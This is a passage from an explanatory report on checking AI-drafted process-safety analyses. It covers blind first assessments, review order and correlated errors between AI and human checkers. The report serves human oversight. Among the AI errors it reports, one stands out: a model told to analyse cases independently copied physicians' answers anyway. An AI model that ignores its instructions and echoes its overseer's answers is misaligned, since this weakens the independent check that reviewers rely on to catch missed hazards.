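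For the node that covers filling the bleach tank, the AI lists overfilling and a leaking hose, and rates the worst consequence as a minor spill. It doesn't consider that a driver might connect a tanker of acid to the tank. Acid reacts with sodium hypochlorite to release chlorine gas, which can kill people nearby. This omission leaves the node with a low rating, so nobody assesses it blind, even though it needs that review.

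The team should instead rate each node using facts that don't depend on the AI's list of hazards, such as what the node contains and how much, which other chemicals arrive at the site, and how many people live or work nearby. Someone should do this before reading the draft. It takes far less time than a HAZOP, and knowing that both acid and bleach arrive by tanker is enough to select the filling node for a second review.

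Using a different AI for the sorting doesn't remove the problem. Tan points out that an automated classifier would need its own check.

The other mistake is to choose individual rows for review. A team might draw 20 rows from a table of 200 and have an engineer analyse each from scratch. This could uncover wrong causes and bad ratings, but even a review of all 200 rows would leave out the siphon, because the table has no row for it.

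Stein's rule has the same weakness if a team takes it literally. It covers "safety-significant AI-generated conclusions", so it doesn't cover the siphon if the AI never mentions it. Choosing a node to review avoids this because the analyst has to consider everything that could go wrong in that part of the plant, including what the draft left out.

The list of nodes can have gaps too. The siphon starts when a maintenance crew drains the water main, and a list based on the skid's own drawing might stop where the bleach enters the main. Tan warns that if reviewers look only at the units assigned to them, anything outside those units "is checked by no one". Tan therefore wants evidence that the units cover the whole requirement, and expects that evidence to rest on a person's judgement because full coverage usually can't be proved.

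For the skid, someone who hasn't seen the AI's list could mark the nodes on a drawing of the whole site. They should also list how people use the system, including during start-up, cleaning and maintenance. The assessment's scope would then include the siphon, although the analyst would still have to think of it.

### What standards and laws already require

Engineers required independent checks long before language models existed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems such as the skid's trip, sets three degrees of independence for whoever assesses whether a system is safe enough: an independent person, an independent department or an independent organisation. The required degree rises with the severity of the possible consequences and with how much the plant relies on the safety system.

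ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, grades independence in a similar way. At the lower grades, a different person or somebody from a different team can do the review. At the highest, the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software and systems, divides independence into three kinds, which Ghanem lists as technical, managerial and financial. Broadly, the checkers should form their own understanding of the problem, decide for themselves what to examine, and have a budget the developers don't control. Technical independence comes closest to a blind first assessment. The other two make it harder for a project manager to cut the review short.

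These grades all describe the checker's relationship to the people who did the work. An assessor from an independent organisation could meet the highest grade and still read the AI's draft before looking at the drawings. Ghanem also doubts that having a separate organisation do the check guarantees different mistakes when the analysts and the checkers use the same AI.

US nuclear rules require less separation between designers and checkers. Criterion III of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces, requires measures to verify or check that a design is adequate, such as design reviews, alternative or simplified calculations, or tests. The checkers must be people other than the original designers, but they may work for the same organisation (Chan Robles, *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*).

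The criterion refers to "individuals or groups", so it is unclear whether an engineer who prompts an AI to write the first draft can count as an independent checker of that draft. The safer reading is that she is one of the designers, because she chose what to ask and what to leave out, and that somebody else should do the check. Under Appendix B, in the version that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, a licence applicant may delegate quality assurance work to contractors, agents or consultants, but remains responsible for the programme.

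The EU's AI Act has an explicit two-person rule, but it covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, rather than safety analysis. Under Article 14(5), which Blue Note Logic reproduces, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines these systems as ones that identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database.

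Even within that narrow scope, the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. It also hasn't taken effect yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved the duties for this category of high-risk system to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

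An AI that drafts a HAZOP doesn't identify people, so Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act does not cover it. The rule also isn't a model for a blind first assessment, because the two people it requires both start from a match the system has already made.

### Where regulators stand on AI in analysis and review

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides between June 2023 and October 2024 and concluded that they are generally sufficient for AI in the industry it regulates, though some areas may need clearer guidance. Its summary lists eight possible gaps, including rules that implicitly assume a person will do a task, software for critical applications, and training.

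That review covered AI use by the companies the NRC regulates. Stein observes that the human-factors guidance of the NRC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise deals with how a regulator should judge other organisations' systems. One NRC guide, for example, expects applicants to justify each decision to automate a task and to show that operators can take over if the automation fails. Stein proposes that the NRC hold its own reviews to the same standard. The agency would have to explain which parts of a safety review it gives to AI and show that its staff could still do them.

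This matters because the NRC already uses AI in its work. NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, last updated in January 2026, lists a tool called SimplifAI that finds and generates text for licensing and oversight. The page assures readers that AI does not replace professional judgement, but describes no step in which a reviewer forms a judgement before reading the tool's output. NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own governance, workforce and AI literacy. In November 2026, NRC's *Super Intelligence* included stronger review of complex licence applications among the uses of AI. (The title reflects a September executive order, after which the agency began replacing the term "artificial intelligence".)

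Applicants may soon give those reviewers AI-written documents as well. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, April 2026) reported a trial in which an AI tool from the company Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day. The US Department of Energy estimated that a team would normally need four to six weeks. The article also reported that the tool didn't always distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. The department wants to set up a formal working group with the NRC.

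That kind of mistake is why the third step of the selection procedure has to include what a deterministic check would miss. Software could confirm that every number in the chapter appears in a source document, but it would not catch a normal operating range presented as a safety limit. Someone who understands the reactor would still have to check what each number means.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, another US nuclear safety body, issued a directive on 29 December 2025 about how it can start using generative AI "without undue risks", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026).

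Stein reports that the IAEA's 2025 guidance on deploying AI in the nuclear power industry recommends matching precautions to risk, which fits with choosing nodes by consequence. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in March 2024 that distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with one as a team. Tan notes that a newer version was still a proposal after a consultation in summer 2026, and that a joint industry standard on machine learning in aircraft systems was also a draft, due at the end of the year. Both deal mainly with AI as part of an aviation product, but a safety team needs rules for AI that helps engineers analyse one.

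International standards bodies have come closer to that question. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. It describes risks and methods but does not set requirements. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, would set requirements and also cover the use of AI to verify safety functions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for the specification, gives February 2025 as the start date and still lists the specification as a project.

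## Deciding what the reviewer sees, and when

After a team has chosen which nodes need a second review, it has to decide when the reviewer may read the AI's draft. An engineer who studies the dosing skid's drawings before reading the draft may find different hazards from one who reads the draft first, even though both have the same documents. Umair Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, modelled this difference in *The Competence Shadow* (March 2026). The "shadow" is the way the AI's output narrows a person's thinking.

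The model compares four ways of combining people and an AI. Siddique chose its inputs as plausible illustrations and states that they are not measurements from safety engineering. Some of the printed results also don't follow from his formulas. The model is still a good place to start because it shows which assumptions the case for a blind first assessment depends on.

### AI first

In AI-first review, the engineer starts from the AI's draft, and the final version contains the AI's hazards plus any she adds. Siddique describes this as the unexamined default in current research. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) follows the same pattern, although its instructions include prompts for criticism. After each section, the tool asks the engineer what to add, remove or expand. It also names areas where it may have missed hazards, but the AI still chooses those areas.

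Siddique scores each arrangement by the share of real hazards that end up in the final analysis. In his example, the engineer alone finds 85% of them (h = 0.85) and the AI alone finds 65% (a = 0.65). Wrong entries don't lower the score, so the model covers omission errors but not commission errors. Four effects in the model reduce the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed.

The AI's list frames the review by suggesting what kind of thing counts as a hazard. If the draft is full of reasons the pump might run too fast, hazards involving a stopped pump are harder to think of. Siddique assumes that the engineer can still find 80% of the possible failures.

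Verifying a draft also leaves less effort for finding what it omits. Checking the existing rows has a clear end, and every finished row looks like progress, whereas a search for missing rows might turn up nothing. Siddique estimates that engineers would spend 60% to 70% of their effort on verifying, and his example leaves 30% for the search.

Engineers may also doubt their own findings when the AI hasn't listed them. An engineer who spots the siphon may wonder why the AI, which has processed far more safety analyses than she has, didn't list it. Siddique assumes that engineers keep 70% of such findings.

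Finally, a manager who sees the AI finish a draft in minutes may cut the time scheduled for the analysis from 40 hours to 24.

Siddique multiplies the four values: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 is about 0.10. The reviewer therefore keeps about a tenth of her usual ability to find what the AI missed. Writing m for that share, the score with one reviewer is:

a + (1 − a) × m × h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

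If the reviewer kept her full ability, the score would be 0.95. Framing lowers it to 0.89, verifying to 0.72, doubt to 0.70 and the shorter schedule to 0.68, which is 17 points below the score of the engineer working alone. Most of the loss comes from the effort spent on verifying.

### Three ways to hold the AI back

In the second arrangement, one or more engineers and the AI each analyse the system without seeing anyone else's work. A lead analyst then merges the results, removes duplicates and settles conflicts. No information passes between them until everyone has finished, so framing, verifying and doubt can't affect the analysis itself. A short schedule still can. For k engineers, the formula is:

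1 − c × s − (1 − c) × (1 − h)^k × (1 − a)

Here c describes how strongly the analysts' misses are linked, and s is the chance that they all share a blind spot. With three engineers, c = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the score is 0.88.

The third arrangement confines the AI to auxiliary tasks. Engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the AI formats the worksheet, fills in templates and cross-references standards. Information goes from the engineer to the AI as requests, and what comes back affects only the presentation. The risk is that a task turns out not to be auxiliary. For example, an AI asked to tidy up the skid's HAZOP might merge two rows that look alike, and one hazard would disappear. The formula is:

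h × (1 − e × b)

With a 3% chance of such a boundary error (e), which affects half the hazards (b), the score is 0.84. Siddique suggests that this arrangement would save 30% of the time spent on auxiliary work. If e rises to 15%, he reports a score of 0.80, but the formula gives 0.79.

In the fourth arrangement, the engineer finishes her own analysis, then gives it to the AI and asks for gaps, other ways in which failures could spread, and further failure modes. She revises her analysis in response. Information flows from the engineer to the AI and back again. Siddique cites work by Shentu and Trapp, whose AI assistant suggests further causes for a fault tree that a person is building. The formula is:

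h + (1 − h) × w × (1 − r) × a = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.90

The engineer accepts a share w of the AI's new findings. The value r describes how far the AI restricts itself to her way of dividing up the system.

A blind first assessment fits either independent analysis or the human-first arrangement, because in both the engineer records her own work before seeing the AI's. The two arrangements differ in whether the AI receives her work.

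### Recalculating the results

Siddique also works out how good the AI must be for AI-first review to do no harm, meaning that the score at least matches an engineer working alone:

a ≥ h × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − m × h)

He prints a threshold of 0.74, but his own values give 0.84, which means the AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer. A team that used the printed figure as an acceptance test could approve an AI that brings the final score to only 0.76.

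The 0.88 for independent analysis has a different problem. It is the score for three engineers and an AI, but it is compared with the score for one engineer. With one engineer and the AI, the formula gives 0.84. Three engineers without the AI would reach 0.88, and adding the AI raises that by less than 0.2 percentage points. The fair comparison for the three-engineer score is AI-first review with three reviewers, which scores 0.73.

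Even the baseline of 0.85 doesn't fit this formula. The formula gives 0.78 for one engineer with no AI, because it subtracts a term for shared blind spots even though nobody else is involved. By this formula, an independent AI helps a lone engineer by about seven points.

Time causes the largest distortion. The printed 0.68 includes a 40% cut in the schedule, and the other three results include no cut at all. Applying the formulas to one engineer under equal conditions changes the picture:

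| Arrangement | As printed | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AI first | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent, then merged | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| AI for auxiliary tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Human first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Human-first review beats AI-first review by 20 points with the full 40 hours but does no better with 24. Siddique treats the schedules differently because he expects managers to cut AI-first reviews the most and to leave independent analysis about 85% of its time. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and he leaves even the 15% cut out of the 0.88. The model probably also exaggerates the effect of lost time, because it assumes that 40% less time means 40% fewer hazards found, when an analyst usually finds more in her first hours than in her last.

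The two-point gap between human-first and independent analysis means little, because only the formula for independent analysis includes a deduction for shared blind spots. Without that deduction, one engineer and an independent AI would reach 0.95.

The model's most useful result is a break-even point that doesn't depend on the four guessed effects. If the engineer's detection rate is 0.85 and the AI's is 0.65, AI-first review does as well as unaided review when she keeps 67% of her usual ability to find what the AI missed. With Siddique's values, she keeps 17% on a full schedule. Experiments on other tasks suggest a higher figure. The mammogram readers in Sánchez's account kept 55% (39% against 71% unaided), and Skitka's students kept 61% (59% against 97%).

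At those rates, AI-first review would score between 0.81 and 0.83 with full time, a loss of two to four points instead of 15. Results from ten readers and a group of students can't establish the figure for a HAZOP, where an omission may be much harder to notice. But they suggest that Siddique is right about the direction of the effect and may have overstated its size.

### Experiments on who goes first

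Making people think before they see advice helps mainly when the advice is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. In some rounds the advice appeared at once. In others, participants had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

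| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate of correct answers to the questions the AI got wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on them. Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference. One reason is that it also reduces reliance on correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Results didn't differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

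Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, changed only whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of defendants in three invented criminal cases, with advice from a supposed AI that was wrong every time. Half of them judged before they saw the advice. Across two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when it came first. Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen on predicting which defendants would miss court or be rearrested. Participants who judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first or not at all.

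These were members of the public, but senior engineers may also be swayed if they read the draft first. Sánchez summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. When it later suggested the wrong category, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82% to 46%. For inexperienced readers, it fell from 80% to 20%.

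The closest test of order among professionals doing their own work found a smaller effect. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the estimates and could revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. For findings that need urgent care, the rates were 67% and 65%.

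Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the AI's output at once and 90% when they made a provisional diagnosis first, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 94%, so following it was usually correct. On the findings where radiologists were most likely to agree about the truth, those who had diagnosed first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%).

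Diagnosing first took no extra time, since both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image. But the eight radiologists who did so changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They also found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. An engineer who so rarely revised an initial answer would avoid the AI's mistakes but also lose most of its help.

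A newer trial with a language model found less resistance. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after answering on their own. Both groups worked through difficult cases based on real patients. Physicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who answered on their own first scored 75%, then 82% after consulting it. The difference between the groups' final scores was 3.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Counting only the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

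This is evidence against a general rule that people should go first. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, and the trial planted no errors, so it mostly measured how well physicians use good advice, whereas a second reviewer in safety analysis is there to catch bad advice. Going first also took somewhat longer, at 688 seconds a case compared with 631. The difference became statistically significant after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not always followed the steps, which raised the 688 to 723.

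Everett and colleagues also found that the AI appeared to copy physicians' answers, which matters for the human-first arrangement. Physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Siddique's r of 0.30 allows for such copying, but the instruction clearly didn't prevent it. An AI that has read an engineer's hazard list without the siphon may be less likely to suggest the siphon.

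Reviewers can't copy the AI's answer if they decide before seeing it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a method in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. By combining the recorded answers, they calculated that this method would be right 4.45 percentage points more often than showing people the AI's advice. The second person would have been needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

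When the AI was wrong, the same scheme did 11.9 points worse than giving people the AI's advice. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and people given correct advice that contradicted their own judgement adopted it in only 34% of cases. When wrong advice contradicted their correct answer, they kept that answer 80% of the time, whereas the independent tiebreaker rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time. So a safety team can borrow this scheme's separation of human and AI judgements but should not let a majority vote decide whether a hazard is real.

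The reviewer should not see a colleague's draft either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. A colleague's draft may therefore be harder to question than an AI's.

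Some attempts to make people think first have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies found forcing people to think first can make automation bias worse.

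These experiments support a blind first assessment for analyses where a missed AI error could do serious harm, but they give much less support for using one everywhere. No participants searched for hazards in an engineering system, a task that takes days and where the main risk is overlooking one.

### From sealed record to final analysis

A team could turn this evidence into a procedure with five steps:

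1. **Prepare.** The team fixes the reviewer's hours and collects the drawings, operating and maintenance procedures, incident records and agreed scope. She does not receive the AI's draft, its summaries or its ratings, or another engineer's analysis.
2. **Seal the first record.** The reviewer writes down the hazards, causes, consequences, protection and ratings, along with what she ruled out and any questions she couldn't answer. A colleague saves a dated copy that nobody can edit.
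3. **Run the AI separately.** It gets the same documents but not her record. After saving its draft, the team can open a new session, give the AI her record and ask what she missed.
4. **Disclose.** The reviewer and a lead analyst open both analyses and match the entries by cause and consequence, because the same hazard may appear under different names.
5. **Reconcile.** They decide what to do with every finding, and write down a reason for each one that they drop or change.

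In step 3, the AI acts first as an independent analyst and then as a challenger. The extra run takes little effort, and the engineer's list could not have influenced the saved draft.

For the skid, part of the reconciliation might look like this:

| Finding | Engineer | AI | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach siphons through the idle pump | Yes | No | Keep. The tank stands above the main, and crews drain the main for maintenance |
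| Trip signal runs through the controller | Yes | Treats the two as separate | Change the fault tree. The wiring drawing shows the shared path |
| Gas from the bleach collects in the pump and stops the flow | No | Yes | Add. The drawing shows no way to vent the gas |
| Pump motor turns backwards and empties the main into the tank | No | Yes | Drop. This type of pump moves liquid the same way whichever way its motor turns |

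Each reason for dropping a hazard refers to a fact about the plant that somebody else can check, so "The AI did not list it" is not a reason to drop the siphon. This rule is meant to counter doubt about findings missing from the AI's list, which can return as soon as both lists are visible. Siddique's formula for independent analysis assumes that the lead analyst keeps every real hazard from every list. If merging the lists lost 30% of the hazards that only the engineer had found, the share he assumes is lost in AI-first review, the proportion of hazards identified would fall by about nine percentage points (0.85 × 0.35 × 0.3).

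The rule has to apply to the AI's findings too, but the form should not make it harder to reject the AI than to agree with it. *Bias in the Loop* tested this with 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports. Participants who had to enter the correct value when they flagged an error made fewer corrections. In a HAZOP, an engineer who must write a paragraph to delete an AI row but can accept it with one click will probably accept too many. Requiring a short reason for accepting each row that only the AI found would even out the effort.

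Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for written reasons when a radiologist disagrees with the AI about a critical finding, or bringing in a second radiologist. They also warn that forcing people to do more can make them less willing to work with an AI. The reconciliation form should therefore be short, with one line for most reasons.

If the reviewer and the lead analyst can't agree, the hazard stays open until someone finds the fact that settles the question. For the siphon, someone might need to visit the site to check whether the tank stands above the main. Keeping disputed hazards lengthens the analysis and can make the important entries harder to find, but the team can fix that later by sorting the list.

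Agreement between the engineer and the AI is weaker evidence if both worked from the same faulty document. For example, both may have copied "analyser trips the pump" from the same out-of-date description. The lead analyst should therefore check the protection listed for the most serious hazards against the latest drawings, even in rows that both found.

### Protecting the hours

The procedure can fail before anyone opens a drawing if a manager shortens the first assessment because the AI can produce a draft in minutes. Siddique calls this a ratchet. The finished table looks as good as before because it doesn't show which hazards were missed, so the manager sees no harm from the first cut and makes another.

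*Stuck on Suggestions* gives some evidence that people also rely more on AI when they have less time. The pathologists in its experiment made estimates both without and with AI advice. On average, their final answers lay about halfway between their own first estimate and the AI's, and they gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure.

In the halfway result, the AI moved pathologists who had already made their own judgement. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), another model of AI use, however, makes the common assumption that the AI's answer pulls only people who see it before judging. Because the AI can also move people who have already judged, the reviewer must not be able to edit the sealed record after disclosure. Any change belongs in the reconciliation table, where other people can see it.

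Siddique's human-first formula gives a rough estimate of how much time a team can cut from the first assessment before the arrangement does worse than an engineer working alone. With his values, that point comes at about 8% of the hours, or about one hour for a node that takes 12 hours without AI. The figure depends on invented inputs and on the assumption that findings fall in proportion to time, so no team should adopt it as a limit. But it shows how small a cut in time could cancel out the AI's contribution.

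A safer rule is to give the first assessment as many hours as the same work took before the team used AI, and to budget the reconciliation separately. The team should set both budgets before it runs the AI and record the hours actually spent. Cutting either budget should require approval from someone who isn't responsible for the project's deadline. Siddique similarly argues that treating the time as freely negotiable is itself a safety-critical decision.

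The AI can still save time elsewhere. It can format the worksheet, and reviewers can check the draft in the usual way for nodes without a blind assessment.

### When the first answer is a token one

The main objection to this procedure is that people may follow it without real effort. An engineer who knows that a complete-looking AI draft will arrive on Thursday has little reason to work hard on her own list on Wednesday. She can write down five obvious hazards, seal the record, and then review the draft as she would have without the procedure. In Siddique's formula, a half-hearted assessment does the same damage as a shortened schedule.

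Everett and colleagues asked 43 physicians to answer before consulting the AI. Even in a supervised one-hour session, six did not follow the steps for every case, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* describes how an AI report can change what reviewers investigate, even if it arrives after they have submitted their reviews, when they know in advance which issues it will check. An engineer who expects the AI to cover pump failures thoroughly may skip them, and nobody will notice if the AI skips them too.

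A team can't hide the existence of the AI, but it can avoid telling the reviewer what the AI's prompt covers. It can also ask for a record that is much harder to fake than a list of five hazards, such as a drawing on which the engineer has traced every path the bleach could take, with the pump running and stopped. The lead analyst should look at the record before opening the AI's draft and send it back if it leaves out part of the node.

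It also helps to follow up on the reviewer's first record. The lead analyst can tell her afterwards which of her findings changed the analysis, and which hazards in the AI's draft she should have found. She deserves credit by name for any hazard that only she found. Judging her by the number of entries would be a mistake, because she could add generic rows such as "operator error". Punishing her for every hazard she missed could tempt her to look at the draft early.

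Nobody has tested these measures in safety engineering. If sealed records stay short and rarely add anything to the AI's draft, the draft may be very good or the engineers may have stopped trying. The team can't tell which from the records alone, so it would also need to test its reviewers on hazards it already knows about.

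## Choosing a second checker that makes different mistakes

A sealed first assessment keeps the AI's draft from influencing the reviewer, but she can still miss the same hazard as the AI. Anyone who thinks of a stopped pump as safe will have trouble thinking of the siphon, and a language model trained on engineers' writing may miss it for the same reason. A second check is most useful when the checker is good at what the writer of the analysis, usually the AI, does badly.

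### Why multiplying two error rates gives the wrong answer

Suppose an AI omits or misdescribes 9.5% of a plant's hazards, and a checker misses 17% of errors. If the checker's misses were unrelated to the AI's errors, 1.6% of the hazards (17% of 9.5%) would still be wrong after the check. The actual share is likely to be higher, because some hazards are hard for both the AI and the checker.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the consequences in 1985 for programs that different people had written to the same specification. Ghanem applies their model to a maker and a checker. Let b be the probability that the maker gets a particular hazard wrong, and t the probability that the checker then misses the error. Both vary from hazard to hazard. If neither person sees the other's work, the probability that an error on that hazard gets past both is b × t. The escape rate for the whole plant is the average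 of b × t over all its hazards, written E[b × t]:

E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E[b] and E[t] are the average rates, 9.5% and 17%. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the checker tends to miss errors more often on the hazards that the maker gets wrong more often, and negative if she tends to miss them less often there. It is zero if she is equally likely to miss any error.

With invented figures, the effect looks like this:

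| Hazards | Share of all hazards | Maker wrong | Checker misses the error | Error escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 9.5% | 17% | 4.5% |

The true escape rate is 4.5%, which is 2.8 points higher than the simple multiplication gave because that calculation left out the covariance. About nine in ten of the escaped errors concern hard hazards, although only a tenth of all hazards are hard.

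Ghanem defines the coincident-failure ratio, ρ, as the true escape rate divided by the rate expected if maker and checker failed independently. Here ρ is 4.45 ÷ 1.615, or about 2.8, whereas independent failures would give a value of 1. Ghanem cites Littlewood and Miller (1989), who showed that deliberately different methods could in theory bring ρ below 1.

Checkers with the same average miss rate can differ a lot in what they let through. All four in this table check the same AI:

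| Checker | Misses, ordinary | Misses, hard | Misses, average | Escape rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles where the AI does | 10% | 80% | 17% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| Equally likely to miss anything | 17% | 17% | 17% | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| Best on the hard hazards | 18% | 8% | 17% | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| Weaker overall, but better on the hard ones | 30% | 20% | 29% | 2.4% | 0.9 |

The last checker misses far more errors on average than the first, but it lets through only about half as many of the AI's errors. A team that picked its checker by general ability would therefore choose the wrong one for checking the AI's work.

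Picking by ρ alone would also be a mistake, because somebody who approves every page without reading it misses every error and still has a ρ of exactly 1. The escape rate matters most, and ρ helps to explain it. When many errors escape, the team needs a more capable checker if ρ is close to 1 and a different kind of checker if ρ is high.

### Estimating ρ

From the checker's side, ρ is her miss rate on the maker's errors divided by her miss rate on errors from elsewhere. In the example, she misses 47% of the AI's errors and 17% of errors in general. A team can measure both rates by giving her material that contains some of the AI's errors and some seeded errors that someone added without using that AI. Ghanem would also include correct entries. Without them, a checker who objected to everything would look perfect.

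The team can recognise the AI's own errors only on a system whose hazards the engineers already know well. An older dosing skid with a thorough HAZOP and twenty years of incident reports might be suitable. The AI analyses the skid from scratch, and the engineers compare the result with what the company has learned about it over the years.

The seeded errors need the same mix of ordinary and hard hazards as the plant. If they were all ordinary, the checker in the example would miss only 10% of them, and ρ would appear to be 4.7. If they were all hard, she would miss 80% and ρ would appear to be 0.6, which would make her look like an ideal partner for the AI.

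Small tests give imprecise estimates of ρ. If a checker misses 9 of the AI's 20 errors and 3 of 20 seeded ones, the estimate of ρ is 3, with an approximate 95% interval from just under 1 to more than 9. With 200 errors of each type and the same proportions, the interval would be about 2.1 to 4.3. Ghanem recommends a separate estimate for each class of fault and a new measurement whenever anyone changes the model. Separate estimates require even more errors. Few safety teams could keep doing this alone, but companies that use the same model could pool their results.

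### The correction that nuclear engineers use

Nuclear engineers have had a rougher way to handle this problem for more than forty years. Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make mistakes while running a plant. One of its best-known methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in a draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

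An analyst who uses THERP first estimates k, the probability that a person fails at a task when earlier events have no influence. If the previous task has failed, the analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, considering how closely related the two tasks are and how near in place and time. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition. Applied to a second checker after a first check has missed an error, they work out as follows:

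| Dependence on the first check | Probability of a second miss | If k is 10% | If k is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 23% | 15% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1, where 1 means certain failure. The weight on certain failure is one twentieth at low dependence, one seventh at moderate and one half at high. The last column shows why separation can matter more than skill. At high dependence, lowering a checker's independent miss rate from 10% to 1% reduces the chance of a second miss only from 55% to 50.5%.

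Yang and Park report that Swain and Guttmann chose the weights without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers still use the original values. Yang and Park have begun to estimate new weights from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the weight ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from 12 to 16 runs. Both actions failed in only one or two of those runs, and the same student performed both, so the results are weak evidence about a separate checker. In a newer NRC method, IDHEAS-G, analysts work out how the first failure changes the situation in which people take later actions.

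Solving the THERP formula for the dependence weight gives a rough measure of how much seeing the AI's output first makes reviewers repeat its misses. Working unaided, the ten mammogram readers described earlier missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed. They missed 61% when they saw its prompts, which gives a weight of 45%. Skitka's students missed 3% of the unannounced events without the aid and 41% with it, a weight of 39%. Both weights are closer to high dependence than to moderate, although they come from a very small study and from students in a simulated cockpit.

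These weights measure only the effect of seeing the AI's output, because each comparison uses the same cancers or events. Cases that are hard for both the AI and the checker can add further shared errors. A blind first assessment removes the effect of seeing the output but does not prevent these errors, so the choice of checker still matters.

### Separately written programs that failed together

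The best evidence on shared difficulty comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once.

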